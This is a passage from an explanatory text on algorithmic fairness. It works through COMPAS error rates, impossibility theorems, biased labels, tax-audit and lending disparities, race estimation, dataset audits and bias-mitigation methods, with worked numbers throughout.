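
Both calculations use the same 805 Black and 349 White defendants whom COMPAS wrongly flagged as likely to reoffend. ProPublica divided each number by all defendants of that race who did not reoffend, which gives 45% for Black defendants and 23% for White defendants. Dividing instead by all defendants of that race whom COMPAS flagged gives 37% and 41%, so a flag was slightly less likely to be wrong for a Black defendant. A judge does not yet know whether a flagged defendant will reoffend, so the judge needs the 37% and 41%.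 In its reply to the company, ProPublica stressed the defendants' point of view. Defendants who would not reoffend care how likely they are to be wrongly flagged, which the 45% and 23% measure.

The gap has practical effects if courts punish people for their scores. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives flagged defendants the maximum penalty, t_max, and everyone else the minimum, t_min. Among people who would not reoffend, the average penalty for Black defendants exceeds that for White defendants by

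(t_max − t_min) × (FPR_Black − FPR_White),

where FPR is the false positive rate. With a minimum of zero and a maximum of 12 months, the table's rates give an extra 2.6 months on average. Equal predictive value does nothing to prevent this.

### Why the rates cannot all match

Chouldechova proved that Northpointe could not have kept predictive value equal and also removed the gaps in both kinds of error. Take a group of N people with base rate p, and let FNR be the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. The group contains pN reoffenders, so the number of correct flags is

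TP = (1 − FNR) × pN.

PPV is the share of all flags that are correct, TP/(TP + FP), where FP is the number of wrong flags. Rearranging gives

FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

The false positive rate is FP divided by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend. Substituting for FP and TP gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are equal, so the false positive rates can match only if the base rates do. Suppose the PPV is 0.6 and the FNR is 0.4 in both groups, and each group has 1,000 people. With a base rate of 50%, the tool correctly flags 300 of the 500 reoffenders and wrongly flags 200 of the 500 non-reoffenders, a false positive rate of 40%. With a base rate of 30%, it correctly flags 180 of the 300 reoffenders and wrongly flags 120 of the 700 non-reoffenders, a false positive rate of 17%.

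The formula is arithmetic, so it applies to judges as well as to software. It explains only part of the disparity in COMPAS's errors. If the tool's overall PPV of 61% and FNR of 37% had applied to both races, the different base rates would have produced false positive rates of 42% for Black defendants and 26% for White defendants, a gap of 16 points compared with the actual 21. The gap in missed reoffenders would have been zero instead of 20 points. Some imbalance was unavoidable at equal predictive value, but the two kinds of error did not both have to favour White defendants.

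Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores, without assuming any threshold. They considered three conditions:

- Scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who will not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who will have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

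A short argument shows why these conflict. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y that of people with it. If a group's scores are calibrated, their overall average equals its base rate, so

(1 − p)x + py = p, and therefore x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p).

Averages of 0.3 and 0.7, for example, fit only a base rate of 50%. If x and y are the same in both groups, the base rates must also be the same, unless x = 0 and y = 1, which means the model predicts every case perfectly.

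Equal base rates make fairness possible but do not guarantee it. In Ruf and Detyniecki's hypothetical insurance example, a third of both men's and women's claims are fraudulent, but the model catches 50% of the men's fraudulent claims and only 29% of the women's. Of the claims it flags, 54% of the men's and 25% of the women's are fraudulent. The theorem does not explain these gaps, because the base rates are equal. The insurer could satisfy all three conditions by giving every claim a score of one third, but that would be useless for finding fraud. The practical question is how much accuracy the insurer can keep while satisfying the conditions.

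### Is approximate fairness good enough?

Exact equality is a demanding standard, and few people would call a model unfair because two rates differ by one percentage point. The formula leaves some room for compromise when base rates are close. With base rates of 50% and 45%, for example, these results are arithmetically possible:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 45% |
|---|---|---|
| PPV | 62% | 59% |
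| Recall | 60% | 61% |
| False positive rate | 37% | 35% |

No rate differs by more than three points. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which the permitted differences can shrink towards zero only if the base rates become nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. This allows modest differences like those in the table, but a developer cannot make all of them as small as they like.

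For COMPAS, where the two races' base rates are 12 points apart, the compromise has a larger downside. Chouldechova calculated that if a tool kept the White defendants' PPV of 59% for both races and lowered the Black false positive rate to the White level, it would have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%. She prefers, at least in some cases, to let the PPV differ, and found that allowing even a small difference makes a wide range of error rates possible. Matching both of the White defendants' error rates exactly would require a Black PPV of about 70%, 11 points higher than the White one. A court could move towards this by flagging Black defendants only at a higher score, but it would then treat two people with the same score differently because of their race.

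The formula shows how large the remaining differences have to be, but whether 11 points is acceptable is a moral judgement.

### What if the base rates are wrong?

The COMPAS base rates count arrests, not crimes. Chouldechova notes that US police solved only 46% of reported violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so some people recorded as non-reoffenders had probably reoffended without getting caught. If police catch a larger share of one group's reoffenders, the data have label bias, and the apparent difference in base rates may be partly or wholly false.

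Such an error can make a fair tool look biased. Suppose each of two groups has 1,000 people, 500 of whom reoffend. A tool flags 500 people in each group and is right about 300 of them, so it satisfies every group measure in the table at the start of this section. Police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in the first group and 60% in the second. The recorded base rates are therefore 40% and 30%. The recorded PPVs are 48% and 36%, because only 240 and 180 of the correct flags lead to an arrest. An auditor would conclude that flags are less reliable for the second group, when the groups differ only in how often police arrest reoffenders.

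Conversely, a tool that predicts arrests equally well in both groups may overstate the criminality of the more heavily policed one. The hospital model described earlier had the same weakness, since its scores matched patients' later spending but not their illness. Measuring the true outcome instead of a proxy may therefore remove the conflict between measures, shrink it or make it worse. The formula holds for any outcome, so the conflict disappears only if the groups' true base rates are equal.

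Mistakes in assembling the data also matter. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year dataset. Correcting this lowered the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive rate is calculated only among people who did not reoffend, and the false negative rate only among those who did, so both barely changed. Positive predictive value (PPV) depends on the proportion of people who reoffend. With the same error rates, the overall PPV would fall from 61% to about 52% at the corrected reoffending rate. The mistake therefore affected the figures that support Northpointe's reply more than it affected ProPublica's main finding.

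### Choosing by the cost of errors

A third response is to choose the measure based on how each kind of mistake affects people. The false positive rate deserves particular attention when a flag leads to jail. When a flag leads to extra medical care, missing a sick person is usually worse than flagging a healthy one, so recall matters more. If a city can inspect only 100 homes a month, PPV also matters, because every wasted visit leaves another home unchecked.

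As in the hiring example, the threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a reoffender is k times as bad as wrongly flagging someone, the threshold is 1/(1 + k). Chouldechova cites estimates of k from 2.6 to more than 15, which put the threshold anywhere from 28% down to about 6%. Those thresholds would lead to very different numbers of people in jail.

If scores are calibrated and each type of error does the same harm whoever is affected, this reasoning gives one threshold for both groups and accepts whatever false positive rates result. Defenders of equalised odds can object that the harm varies from person to person. If a wrongful detention does more harm to someone whose community is already over-policed, Hellman's argument about compounding injustice gives a reason for a higher threshold. But the court would have to defend setting that threshold by race rather than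 by a more direct sign of how much harm a person would suffer.

The estimates of k need scrutiny. Among the 7,214 people in ProPublica's error analysis, COMPAS wrongly flagged 1,282 people and missed 1,216 reoffenders. If a wrong flag counts as 1 and a missed reoffender as k, these errors total 1,282 + 1,216k. Flagging everybody would miss no one but wrongly flag all 3,963 non-reoffenders, for a total of 3,963. That total is lower than COMPAS's if k is above 2.2, or above about 3.2 after correcting the reoffending rate, and most of the cited range is above both thresholds. Flagging everybody would also satisfy demographic parity and equalised odds, since all defendants would get the same treatment, but few people would accept it if a flag meant jail.

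## How can bias be found when the records hide it?

Most fairness measures compare a model's predictions with recorded outcomes, so they can mislead when the records are biased. In the earlier hiring example, managers hired 80% of the qualified applicants from group A and 40% of those from group B. Suppose a model reproduces these decisions perfectly. If an auditor treats "hired" as the truth, the model has a recall of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups. Measured against actual qualifications, its recall is 80% for A and 40% for B.

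A test for demographic parity would reveal a difference, because the model recommends 40% of applicants from group A and 20% from group B. But the company can reply that group B had fewer suitable applicants, and nothing in its records contradicts this.

Developers can do harm by enforcing equality on such records. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, give an example in which a quarter of one group's labels are wrong and the other group's are all correct. A model required to have equal recall achieves 50% in both groups on the recorded labels. On the true labels, its recall is 50% for the group with accurate records and 67% for the other. Without the requirement, recall on the true labels would have been 100% and 67%, so the requirement halved recall for the group with accurate records without improving it for the other.

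### How many hidden cases would change the result?

An auditor who distrusts the labels can calculate how wrong they would have to be to overturn a finding. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova did this for COMPAS in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020). They assumed that the records identified every Black reoffender but missed some White ones, and that nobody was wrongly arrested.

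A statistical test on recorded arrests found no sign that Black and White defendants with the same COMPAS score were rearrested at different rates. That result would reverse if just 20 White defendants, all with a score of 8, had reoffended without being arrested. If no more than 10% of the reoffenders at any score could have escaped arrest, 30 would be enough. These are worst cases, and the same number of people spread across the scores might not change the result. In Pennsylvania sentencing data, a risk score appeared to overestimate White offenders' risk, but the discrepancy could disappear if as few as 6.9% of White reoffenders had escaped arrest.

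ProPublica's finding about false positives is harder to overturn. Suppose White defendants really reoffended as often as Black defendants. Then about 294 of the 1,488 White defendants recorded as non-reoffenders had reoffended without getting caught. If COMPAS had flagged none of those 294, the White false positive rate would be at its highest, 349/(1,488 − 294), or 29%, which is still well below the Black rate of 45%. If COMPAS had flagged all 294, the White rate would be 5%. Unequal arrests on this scale could therefore be hiding a larger gap but could not account for the one ProPublica found.

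### Evidence from outside the old decisions

A second measure of the outcome can help reveal bias if it does not share the errors of the first. Blood tests provided such a measure for the hospital model, and a health survey provided one for drug crime in Oakland. Fogliato and colleagues cite limited evidence that unequal policing is not a major factor in arrests for violent crime, so an auditor could check whether a result based on all arrests also holds for violent crime arrests alone. A second measure is less useful if it comes from the same source as the first, such as performance reviews by the managers who did the hiring.

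Selective labels need a different approach because outcomes are missing for people who were turned down. Say a bank lends to 600 of 1,000 applicants from a district and 540 repay. The other 400 might all have repaid or all have defaulted, so the district's true repayment rate could be anywhere from 54% to 94%. If the bank now lends to 100 of the 400, chosen at random, and 70 repay, the estimate for the district is 82%, give or take about 3 points. To get this estimate, the bank makes 30 bad loans. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies what can be inferred about a model's accuracy and fairness when outcomes are available only for the selected cases.

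The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, already examines some returns at random. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimated that it audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers in 2014, although it does not record race. Ordinary audits can't show whether Black taxpayers underreported more tax, because the IRS chose whom to examine. The researchers therefore added nearly 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014 and used Bayes' rule:

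P(audited | race, k) = P(k | audited, race) × P(audited | race) / P(k | race),

where k is an amount of underreported tax. The random audits supply the denominator. If the IRS audits 2% of a group, 30% of those it audits underreport by more than $5,000, and random audits find that 15% of the whole group do, then the audit rate among these underreporters is 0.30 × 0.02/0.15, or 4%.

Elzayn and colleagues applied this to people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers on low and middle incomes. The IRS audited Black claimants at a higher rate than other claimants at every level of underreporting. The researchers also used the random audits to simulate other ways of choosing returns. Selecting claimants who had overclaimed the most in credits led to more audits of Black claimants, while selecting those who had underreported the most tax overall led to fewer. The IRS says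 that its main programme for auditing these claimants looks for overclaimed credits. As at the hospital, much of the disparity came from what the organisation chose to predict.

### Changing only the name

Paired tests, such as the name-swapping tests of language models, do not require the tester to know the true outcome. The tester counts the pairs in which only one of the two versions succeeds.

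If only the White name succeeds in 30 of 1,000 pairs and only the Black name succeeds in 15, the gap is 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 2.8. (A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples.) Comparing 1,000 unrelated applicants from each group would be much less precise, because with success rates near 30%, chance alone would make the gap uncertain by about 4 percentage points either way.

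A model's response to a distinctively Black name may partly reflect class rather than race. Elzayn and colleagues cite research suggesting that Black Americans with more distinctively Black names have lower socioeconomic status. Testers can use several names per group, or replace the name with another signal, such as membership of a student association.

The hospital model would have passed a paired test, which changes a patient's recorded race and holds every other detail constant. The model did not use race, so its score would have stayed the same.

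### When nobody has recorded race or income

US companies that offer credit cards and car loans generally may not require applicants to state their race, yet they have to show that they do not discriminate. Auditors can estimate race using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname and address with census data. For race r, surname s and location g,

P(r | s, g) ∝ P(s | r) × P(g | r) × P(r).

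Suppose 12% of the population is Black. A certain surname is six times as common among Black people as among others, and Black people are twice as likely as others to live in a certain neighbourhood. The odds that someone with that surname and address is Black are 12 × 6 × 2 to 88, or 144 to 88, a probability of 62%. The formula assumes that surname and location are unrelated among people of the same race, which is rarely quite true.

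A US consumer finance regulator used BISG in a case that led to a $98 million fine against a car lender. Critics said the method exaggerated racial gaps. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains how this can happen. In its examples, 100 loan applicants live in a rich neighbourhood and 100 in a poor one. Group A makes up 70% of the rich neighbourhood and 30% of the poor one, and group B makes up the rest. An auditor who knows only the addresses might assign each applicant to their neighbourhood's majority group, or might count each applicant from the rich neighbourhood as 0.7 of a person from A and 0.3 from B, and do the reverse for the poor neighbourhood. The table shows the gap in approval rates each method finds. The last row adds a lender that favours group A.

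| Lending policy | True gap | Assigning everyone to the majority | Weighting by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves all rich applicants and no poor ones | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Favours B by 10 points in each neighbourhood | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| Favours A by 10 points in each neighbourhood | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

Assigning people to the majority exaggerates the gap because it treats a difference between neighbourhoods as a difference between groups. Weighting measures the gap exactly if neighbours from different groups get the same treatment. If they don't, weighting spreads the difference in their treatment across both groups, so it understates the gap in the last row, where the lender does discriminate.

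Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in about 17 million US mortgage applications for which race was known. When both methods used only the racial make-up of each applicant's area, the assignment method overstated the gaps and the weighting method understated them. Raising the certainty required to assign a race to 90% left 63% of applications unclassified and increased the overstatement.

Elzayn and colleagues used these opposite errors to estimate a range for the racial gap in audit rates. Weighting gave a gap of 0.81 percentage points. Fitting a straight line to audit rates against the estimated probability of being Black, then comparing its values at 0% and 100%, gave 1.34 points. The true gap lies between the two estimates if two conditions hold. Among people with the same estimated probability, Black taxpayers must face more audits than others, and among people of the same race,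 those with a higher estimated probability must face more audits.

To check the conditions, government economists matched about 2.5 million tax records to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. Both conditions held for taxpayers as a whole. The economists could not confirm the second condition for people who did not claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, and in the North Carolina data that group's true gap was slightly above the supposed upper limit.

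Auditors can estimate income from area statistics in the same way, for example by giving every household in an area a 40% chance of being poor if 40% of households there are poor. This leads to the same error if an organisation treats poor households worse than their richer neighbours, because weighting by area will understate the gap.

### Small groups and overlapping groups

Even with perfect labels and recorded race, an audit can have too few cases to detect a difference. If a model makes errors in a fraction p of n cases, an approximate 95% confidence interval for its true error rate is

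p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If an auditor finds 10 errors in 50 cases from the smaller group, the observed rate is 20% and the interval runs from 9% to 31%. (A method better suited to small samples gives 11% to 33%.) If the model's error rate for the majority is 15%, the smaller group's rate could plausibly be the same or twice as high. With 1,000 errors in 5,000 cases, the interval is 18.9% to 21.1%, which rules out both possibilities. Even if the auditor finds no errors in 50 cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%.

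A group often has far fewer relevant cases than members. Recall, for example, depends only on people who have the outcome, so if 5% of a group has a disease, a sample of 1,000 members contains about 50 cases. An auditor needs about 900 relevant cases from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 15% and 20%.

Dividing people by several characteristics makes the shortage worse. Two sexes, five racial groups and six age bands make 60 combinations, so a test set of 5,000 has an average of 83 people in each, and far fewer in the rarest. Testing all 60 at the usual 5% significance level would also produce about three false alarms even if the model treated everyone alike. Auditors can correct for this with a stricter standard, but then they need more cases. To reduce the shortage, they can collect extra cases from small groups and reweight them when calculating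 overall rates.

Checking for bias on one characteristic at a time can hide which groups are harmed most. Elzayn and colleagues estimated that the racial gap among all claimants of the tax credit was between 2 and 3 percentage points. The gap was more than 4 points among unmarried men who claimed dependents, and much smaller among unmarried women and couples filing jointly.

### Checking the dataset before training

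Good documentation can reveal some problems before anyone trains a model. It states who collected the data, whom they could reach, who assigned the labels and which records were removed. Several routine removals can together shrink a group's share of the data, even if none looks drastic alone. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the original records, and three cleaning steps each keep 80% of its records and 90% of everyone else's. The group's share falls to about 15%.

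A coverage check compares the people in a dataset with those the model will be used on. *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (Cincinnati Children's, 2026) describes research on how children are underrepresented in public medical imaging datasets. Counting the people in a dataset by age can reveal this gap.

Shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data for a reason unrelated to the task, are harder to spot and may fail elsewhere. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes skin images from a cancer clinic and a general clinic. Doctors use rulers to track tumours, so rulers often appeared in the cancer clinic's images, and a model could learn to associate them with cancer. Another model learned to associate doctors' pen marks with malignant growths, and gave 40% more false positives when marks were present.

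The August 2026 article was about G-AUDIT, a tool that researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed to find such patterns. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, explain that it gives each recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the year of an image, two scores. Utility measures how much the attribute A reveals about the label Y:

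MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where H is uncertainty measured in bits. If half the images show cancer, H(Y) is 1 bit. If rulers appear in 80% of the cancer images and 20% of the others, knowing whether there is a ruler reduces the uncertainty to 0.72 bits, so the utility is 0.28 before G-AUDIT's adjustment for chance. Detectability measures how well a separate model can work out the attribute from the image alone. An attribute that scores high on both is a possible shortcut.

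Drenkow and colleagues tested G-AUDIT on a public collection of 25,331 skin images, labelled as malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions, but a model could still infer the original height and width, which may indicate the camera or clinic. To estimate the possible damage, they added an artificial mark that was about as useful for predicting cancer as the original dimensions, trained a model, and then reversed the link between the mark and cancer in the test images. The model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one, fell by about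 0.2. This is a worst case, since at a new clinic the mark would more likely be unrelated to cancer than have the opposite link.

The zero for skin colour means only that skin colour did not help predict the label in this collection. A model could still be less accurate for some people, and a dataset with hardly any dark-skinned patients could produce the same score.

G-AUDIT also examined 5,201 passages from medical records, labelled for whether doctors had used stigmatising language. In two of the three tasks, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. But a model that relied on specialty could treat groups differently, because all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. In a third test, on 34,386 intensive-care records, missing measurements were among the most detectable attributes. For this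 test, the researchers merged or dropped categories with fewer than 100 people, including Guatemalan and Honduran patients, so the audit could not assess those groups separately.

It is hard to know whether an audit has found all the bias in a dataset. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* points out that nobody knows the true amount of bias in real clinical data, so it tests an audit on artificial data with a known bias planted in it. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which describes the forerunner of G-AUDIT, reports, based on hundreds of trained models, that its method reliably found nearly imperceptible artefacts in medical images.

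G-AUDIT does not check the labels, so an expert has to judge whether a link it finds is legitimate. In the hiring example, it could flag group membership if a model can infer membership from postcode, but the result would not show whether group B was less qualified or the managers had been unfair.

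## How can bias be reduced, and what does it cost?

A developer who finds bias in a model can look for better data, adjust the training data (pre-processing), change how the model learns (in-processing), or change how its scores become decisions (post-processing). These methods suit models that predict a recorded outcome. For language models, developers instead use prompts, preference training or edits to activations.

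### Better labels and data

Choosing a better label corrects the error at its source, as in the hospital study, where researchers replaced spending with chronic conditions as the label. Extra records help if a group is missing from the training data, but not if the labels reflect prejudice. Better features can also help. A lender that knows recent immigrants' rent payment history can tell good risks from bad ones instead of giving them all a middling score. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, propose a way to adjust a model's decisions, but recommend it only when investing in better features and data is no longer an option.

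Careful ordinary training can reduce bias as much as a special method. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared fairness methods on image models and on models that combine images with text. A well-tuned ordinary model could match or beat the fairness methods, and no method was best on every dataset. Adding random variations to the training images improved both fairness and accuracy on several datasets, although it was not designed to reduce bias.

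### Reweighing and relabelling the records

If better labels are not available, a developer can change how much each record counts. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe a method called reweighing, which gives each record the weight

P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group, outcome).

Each record's weight is the share of records that would have its combination of group and outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual share. Suppose a bank approved 300 of 500 applicants from group A and 100 of 500 from group B. Half of all applicants belong to A and 40% of all applicants were approved, so if the two were unrelated, approved members of A would make up 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the records. They make up 30%, so each gets a weight of 0.20/0.30 = 0.67.

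| | Records | Weight | Weighted records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, group A | 300 | 0.67 | 200 |
| Rejected, group A | 200 | 1.5 | 300 |
| Approved, group B | 100 | 2.0 | 200 |
| Rejected, group B | 400 | 0.75 | 300 |

Both weighted approval rates are now 40%. During training, the algorithm multiplies its error on each record by the record's weight, so a mistake about an approved member of B counts three times as much as one about an approved member of A. (Utilities can use a different set of weights to correct for which homes they chose to inspect for theft.)

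Reweighing does not correct any label. Suppose that 300 people in each group deserved a loan, and that the bank's staff approved all 300 in A but only 100 in B. The other 200 are still marked "rejected". If the model can infer group membership from other features, it learns a score of 1.00 for qualified members of A. For qualified members of B it learns

(100 × 2.0) / (100 × 2.0 + 200 × 0.75) = 0.57,

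up from 0.33 without the weights. That is enough if the bank approves everyone above 0.5. But if it has money for only 300 loans and gives them to the people with the highest scores, all 300 go to A.

Kamiran and Calders also describe relabelling, which they call "massaging". A preliminary model ranks the records, and the developer then changes the most promising rejections in B to approvals and the weakest approvals in A to rejections. The number of changes needed in each group is

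gap × n_A × n_B / n = 0.4 × 500 × 500 / 1,000 = 100.

Both groups now have 200 approvals. The staff had wrongly rejected 200 people in B, and under the new labels 100 people in each group are wrongly rejected. The method keeps the total number of approvals fixed, so in this example it moves half of the wrongful rejections to the other group without reducing their number. Kamiran and Calders defend the fixed total for cases where resources are limited, such as university places.

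Some learning algorithms cannot weight records, so a developer may duplicate some and drop others instead. Kamiran and Calders tested this on US census records of 48,842 people, using a decision tree to predict who had a high income. The tree's rate of high-income predictions was 16.5 percentage points higher for men than for women, and deleting sex from the records left the gap unchanged. Duplicating and dropping borderline records reduced the gap to 3.3 points, but accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%.

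A smaller gap in the adjusted records can be misleading. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) cites a hiring study by Sariola and colleagues in which resampling appeared to achieve parity on the usual measures. When the researchers measured the result with data from an audit study, a disparity of about 10% remained.

### Fairness constraints and adversarial training

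In-processing leaves the records alone and changes what the algorithm tries to achieve. A common approach is to minimise the error rate subject to a limit on unfairness. For demographic parity, the problem is to minimise

P(h(X) ≠ Y), subject to |P(h(X) = 1 | group g) − P(h(X) = 1)| ≤ ε for every group g,

where h(X) is the model's decision and ε is the permitted difference between a group's approval rate and the overall rate. With ε = 0.02, two groups' rates can differ by at most four percentage points.

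*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) explains a widely used algorithm for solving this problem, introduced by Agarwal and colleagues in 2018. The algorithm trains a model and checks whether it meets the limits. If the model approves too few members of B, the algorithm raises the penalty for rejecting them and trains again. Each round, it adds weight to the limit that the model breaks by the most. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on fairness methods, the algorithm works with any learning method that gives yes-or-no predictions. It produces a random mixture of models, so two identical applicants can get different answers.

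Adversarial training uses two models. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) trained one to predict an outcome and the other, the adversary, to guess the person's group from that prediction. If the adversary guesses no better with the prediction than without it, the prediction contains no information about the group, a condition called demographic parity. For equalised odds, the adversary also receives the true outcome, so the prediction helps it only if it contains information about the group that the true outcome does not.

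A model learns by repeatedly changing its internal weights in the direction that reduces its error. Let g be the gradient of the predictor's error, meaning the direction of change that would increase it fastest, and let h be the same for the adversary's error. The predictor's weights move in the opposite direction to

g − proj_h(g) − αh.

The first term reduces the predictor's own error. The second removes the part of that step that would affect the adversary, and the third makes the adversary's task harder by an amount that depends on α. With g = (3, 1), h = (1, 0) and α = 0.5, the expression equals (−0.5, 1), so the first weight increases, which raises the adversary's error, and the second decreases, which improves the predictions.

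This made the error rates for men and women nearly equal on an older set of census data, and reduced accuracy from 86.0% to 84.5%. Zhang and colleagues warn that the method is "hard to get right", because training quickly breaks down if the settings are wrong. They had to increase α gradually to get equalised odds instead of something closer to demographic parity.

### Separate thresholds for each group

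Post-processing changes the score that each group needs for a favourable decision from a finished model. Hardt and colleagues propose a standard called equal opportunity, which requires equal recall for the favourable outcome. In lending, this means people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. The lender uses past scores and outcomes to find the threshold in each group that would have approved, say, 80% of the people who repaid, then applies those thresholds to new applicants.

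Equalised odds is harder to achieve because people who would default must also have equal chances of approval across groups. Suppose a lender's thresholds approve 20% of future defaulters in both groups A and B, but 80% of future repayers in A and only 60% in B, because the score is less informative about B. The lender can match the rates by discarding information about A. It ignores the scores of a random third of A's applicants and approves one in five of them by lottery. A's repayers are then approved at a rate of (2/3 × 80%) + (1/3 × 20%) = 60%, and its defaulters stay at 20%.

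Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to estimate what the different standards would cost a lender. They assumed the lender makes money on anyone with at least an 82% chance of avoiding default.

| Rule for setting thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each racial group | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
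| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With one threshold for everyone, Black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than White or Asian people who would not. The percentages are illustrative because "default" meant falling at least 90 days behind on any account, which is far more common than defaulting on a particular new loan.

Hardt and colleagues argue that a lender should bear this cost because the lender, unlike an applicant, can make the score more informative by collecting better data. Equalised odds would then cost the lender less.

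### Which methods work best?

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) states that in-processing typically gives the best balance between accuracy and fairness. Cruz and Hardt (2023) found otherwise in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. They trained 11,000 models on six datasets, most of them large sets of US census records, using two pre-processing methods, three in-processing methods and ordinary training. They took the most accurate model for each task and adjusted its thresholds for each racial group. At every level of equality in error rates, the adjusted model was at least as accurate as all the others.

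According to Cruz and Hardt, earlier comparisons favoured more complex methods because researchers often gave those methods a better underlying model, or allowed them approximate equality while requiring exact equality from the thresholds. Training with the constraint method also took about ten times as long as ordinary training. Their result applies to tabular data from which a good model can extract most of the available information, and to organisations that know each person's group when they make the decision.

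Evidence from a wider range of datasets is less clear. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) applied seven methods for reducing bias to 44 datasets. Using different protected characteristics and five random splits of the data, they trained 5,440 models, including ordinary ones for comparison. Many of the methods' effects on fairness or accuracy were no larger than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and larger gains in fairness often came with losses in accuracy. No method was consistently best. For every method, it mattered how well the dataset's other features predicted the protected characteristic.

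The two studies are compatible. Cruz and Hardt searched for the most accurate model before setting thresholds, while Simson and colleagues applied thresholds to a standard logistic regression and used some small datasets.

Narla tested separate decision thresholds for each group, set to achieve demographic parity, in eight evaluations, including lending, health care and law-school records. The thresholds narrowed 9 of 14 gaps that had been above 20 percentage points, but widened 3 of 4 that had been below 5 points. Four of the five failures to narrow a large gap came from tiny groups, such as the single Native American defendant in a COMPAS test set, and disappeared when Narla ignored groups with fewer than 30 records. The fifth disappeared when Narla chose the thresholds on records that the model had not trained on. The three small gaps that widened grew by at most 2.2 points, and two of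 them were between types of business, not groups of people.

Other recent comparisons also give reason not to choose a method by reputation. *FairSelect* (2026) tested methods on artificial and clinical data. Only a minority of runs with a single method improved fairness, and some increased the disparities, but combinations of methods did better. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) found that traditional methods gave fairer and more accurate results on tabular data than methods based on language models.

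### Does fairness reduce accuracy?

Kamiran and Calders proved that some loss is unavoidable if the recorded labels are the standard. Take a model that reproduces the records perfectly. If the total number of approvals stays fixed, closing a gap between two groups reduces accuracy by at least

2 × (share in A) × (share in B) × gap.

For the bank, this is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points. Real models usually lose less because many of their predictions are uncertain, and a developer can change the decisions closest to the threshold.

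The bank's staff had wrongly rejected 200 of the 1,000 applicants. A model that copies their decisions is 100% accurate on the bank's records but 80% accurate on who deserved a loan. A model that approves all 600 qualified applicants is 80% accurate on the records and 100% accurate on who deserved a loan. Switching from the first model to the second therefore lowers accuracy by 20 points if the test uses the bank's records as labels, and raises it by 20 points if the labels show who deserved a loan.

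Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, found this reversal in real data. They used records of 856 school pupils with two sets of labels, one recording people's guesses about how each pupil would do and the other recording the pupils' actual results. They trained models on the guesses with ten fairness methods. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the guesses but more accurate when measured against the actual results. The dataset is small, and the actual results may also reflect some bias. Few datasets have a second set of labels, so most benchmarks cannot separate a real loss of accuracy from the removal of a prejudice.

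Reducing bias can cause a real loss of accuracy when the labels are right and the groups' base rates differ. Demographic parity then requires even a perfect model to make mistakes. Equal opportunity does not, because a perfect model already has a recall of 100% in every group.

The loss can be tiny even when researchers test on ordinary recorded labels. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four programmes with limited places:

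- mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of jail in Johnson County, Kansas
- safety inspections of apartment buildings in San Jose, California
- support for 10,000 pupils at risk of leaving school in El Salvador
- help for 1,000 American classroom projects at risk of not being funded

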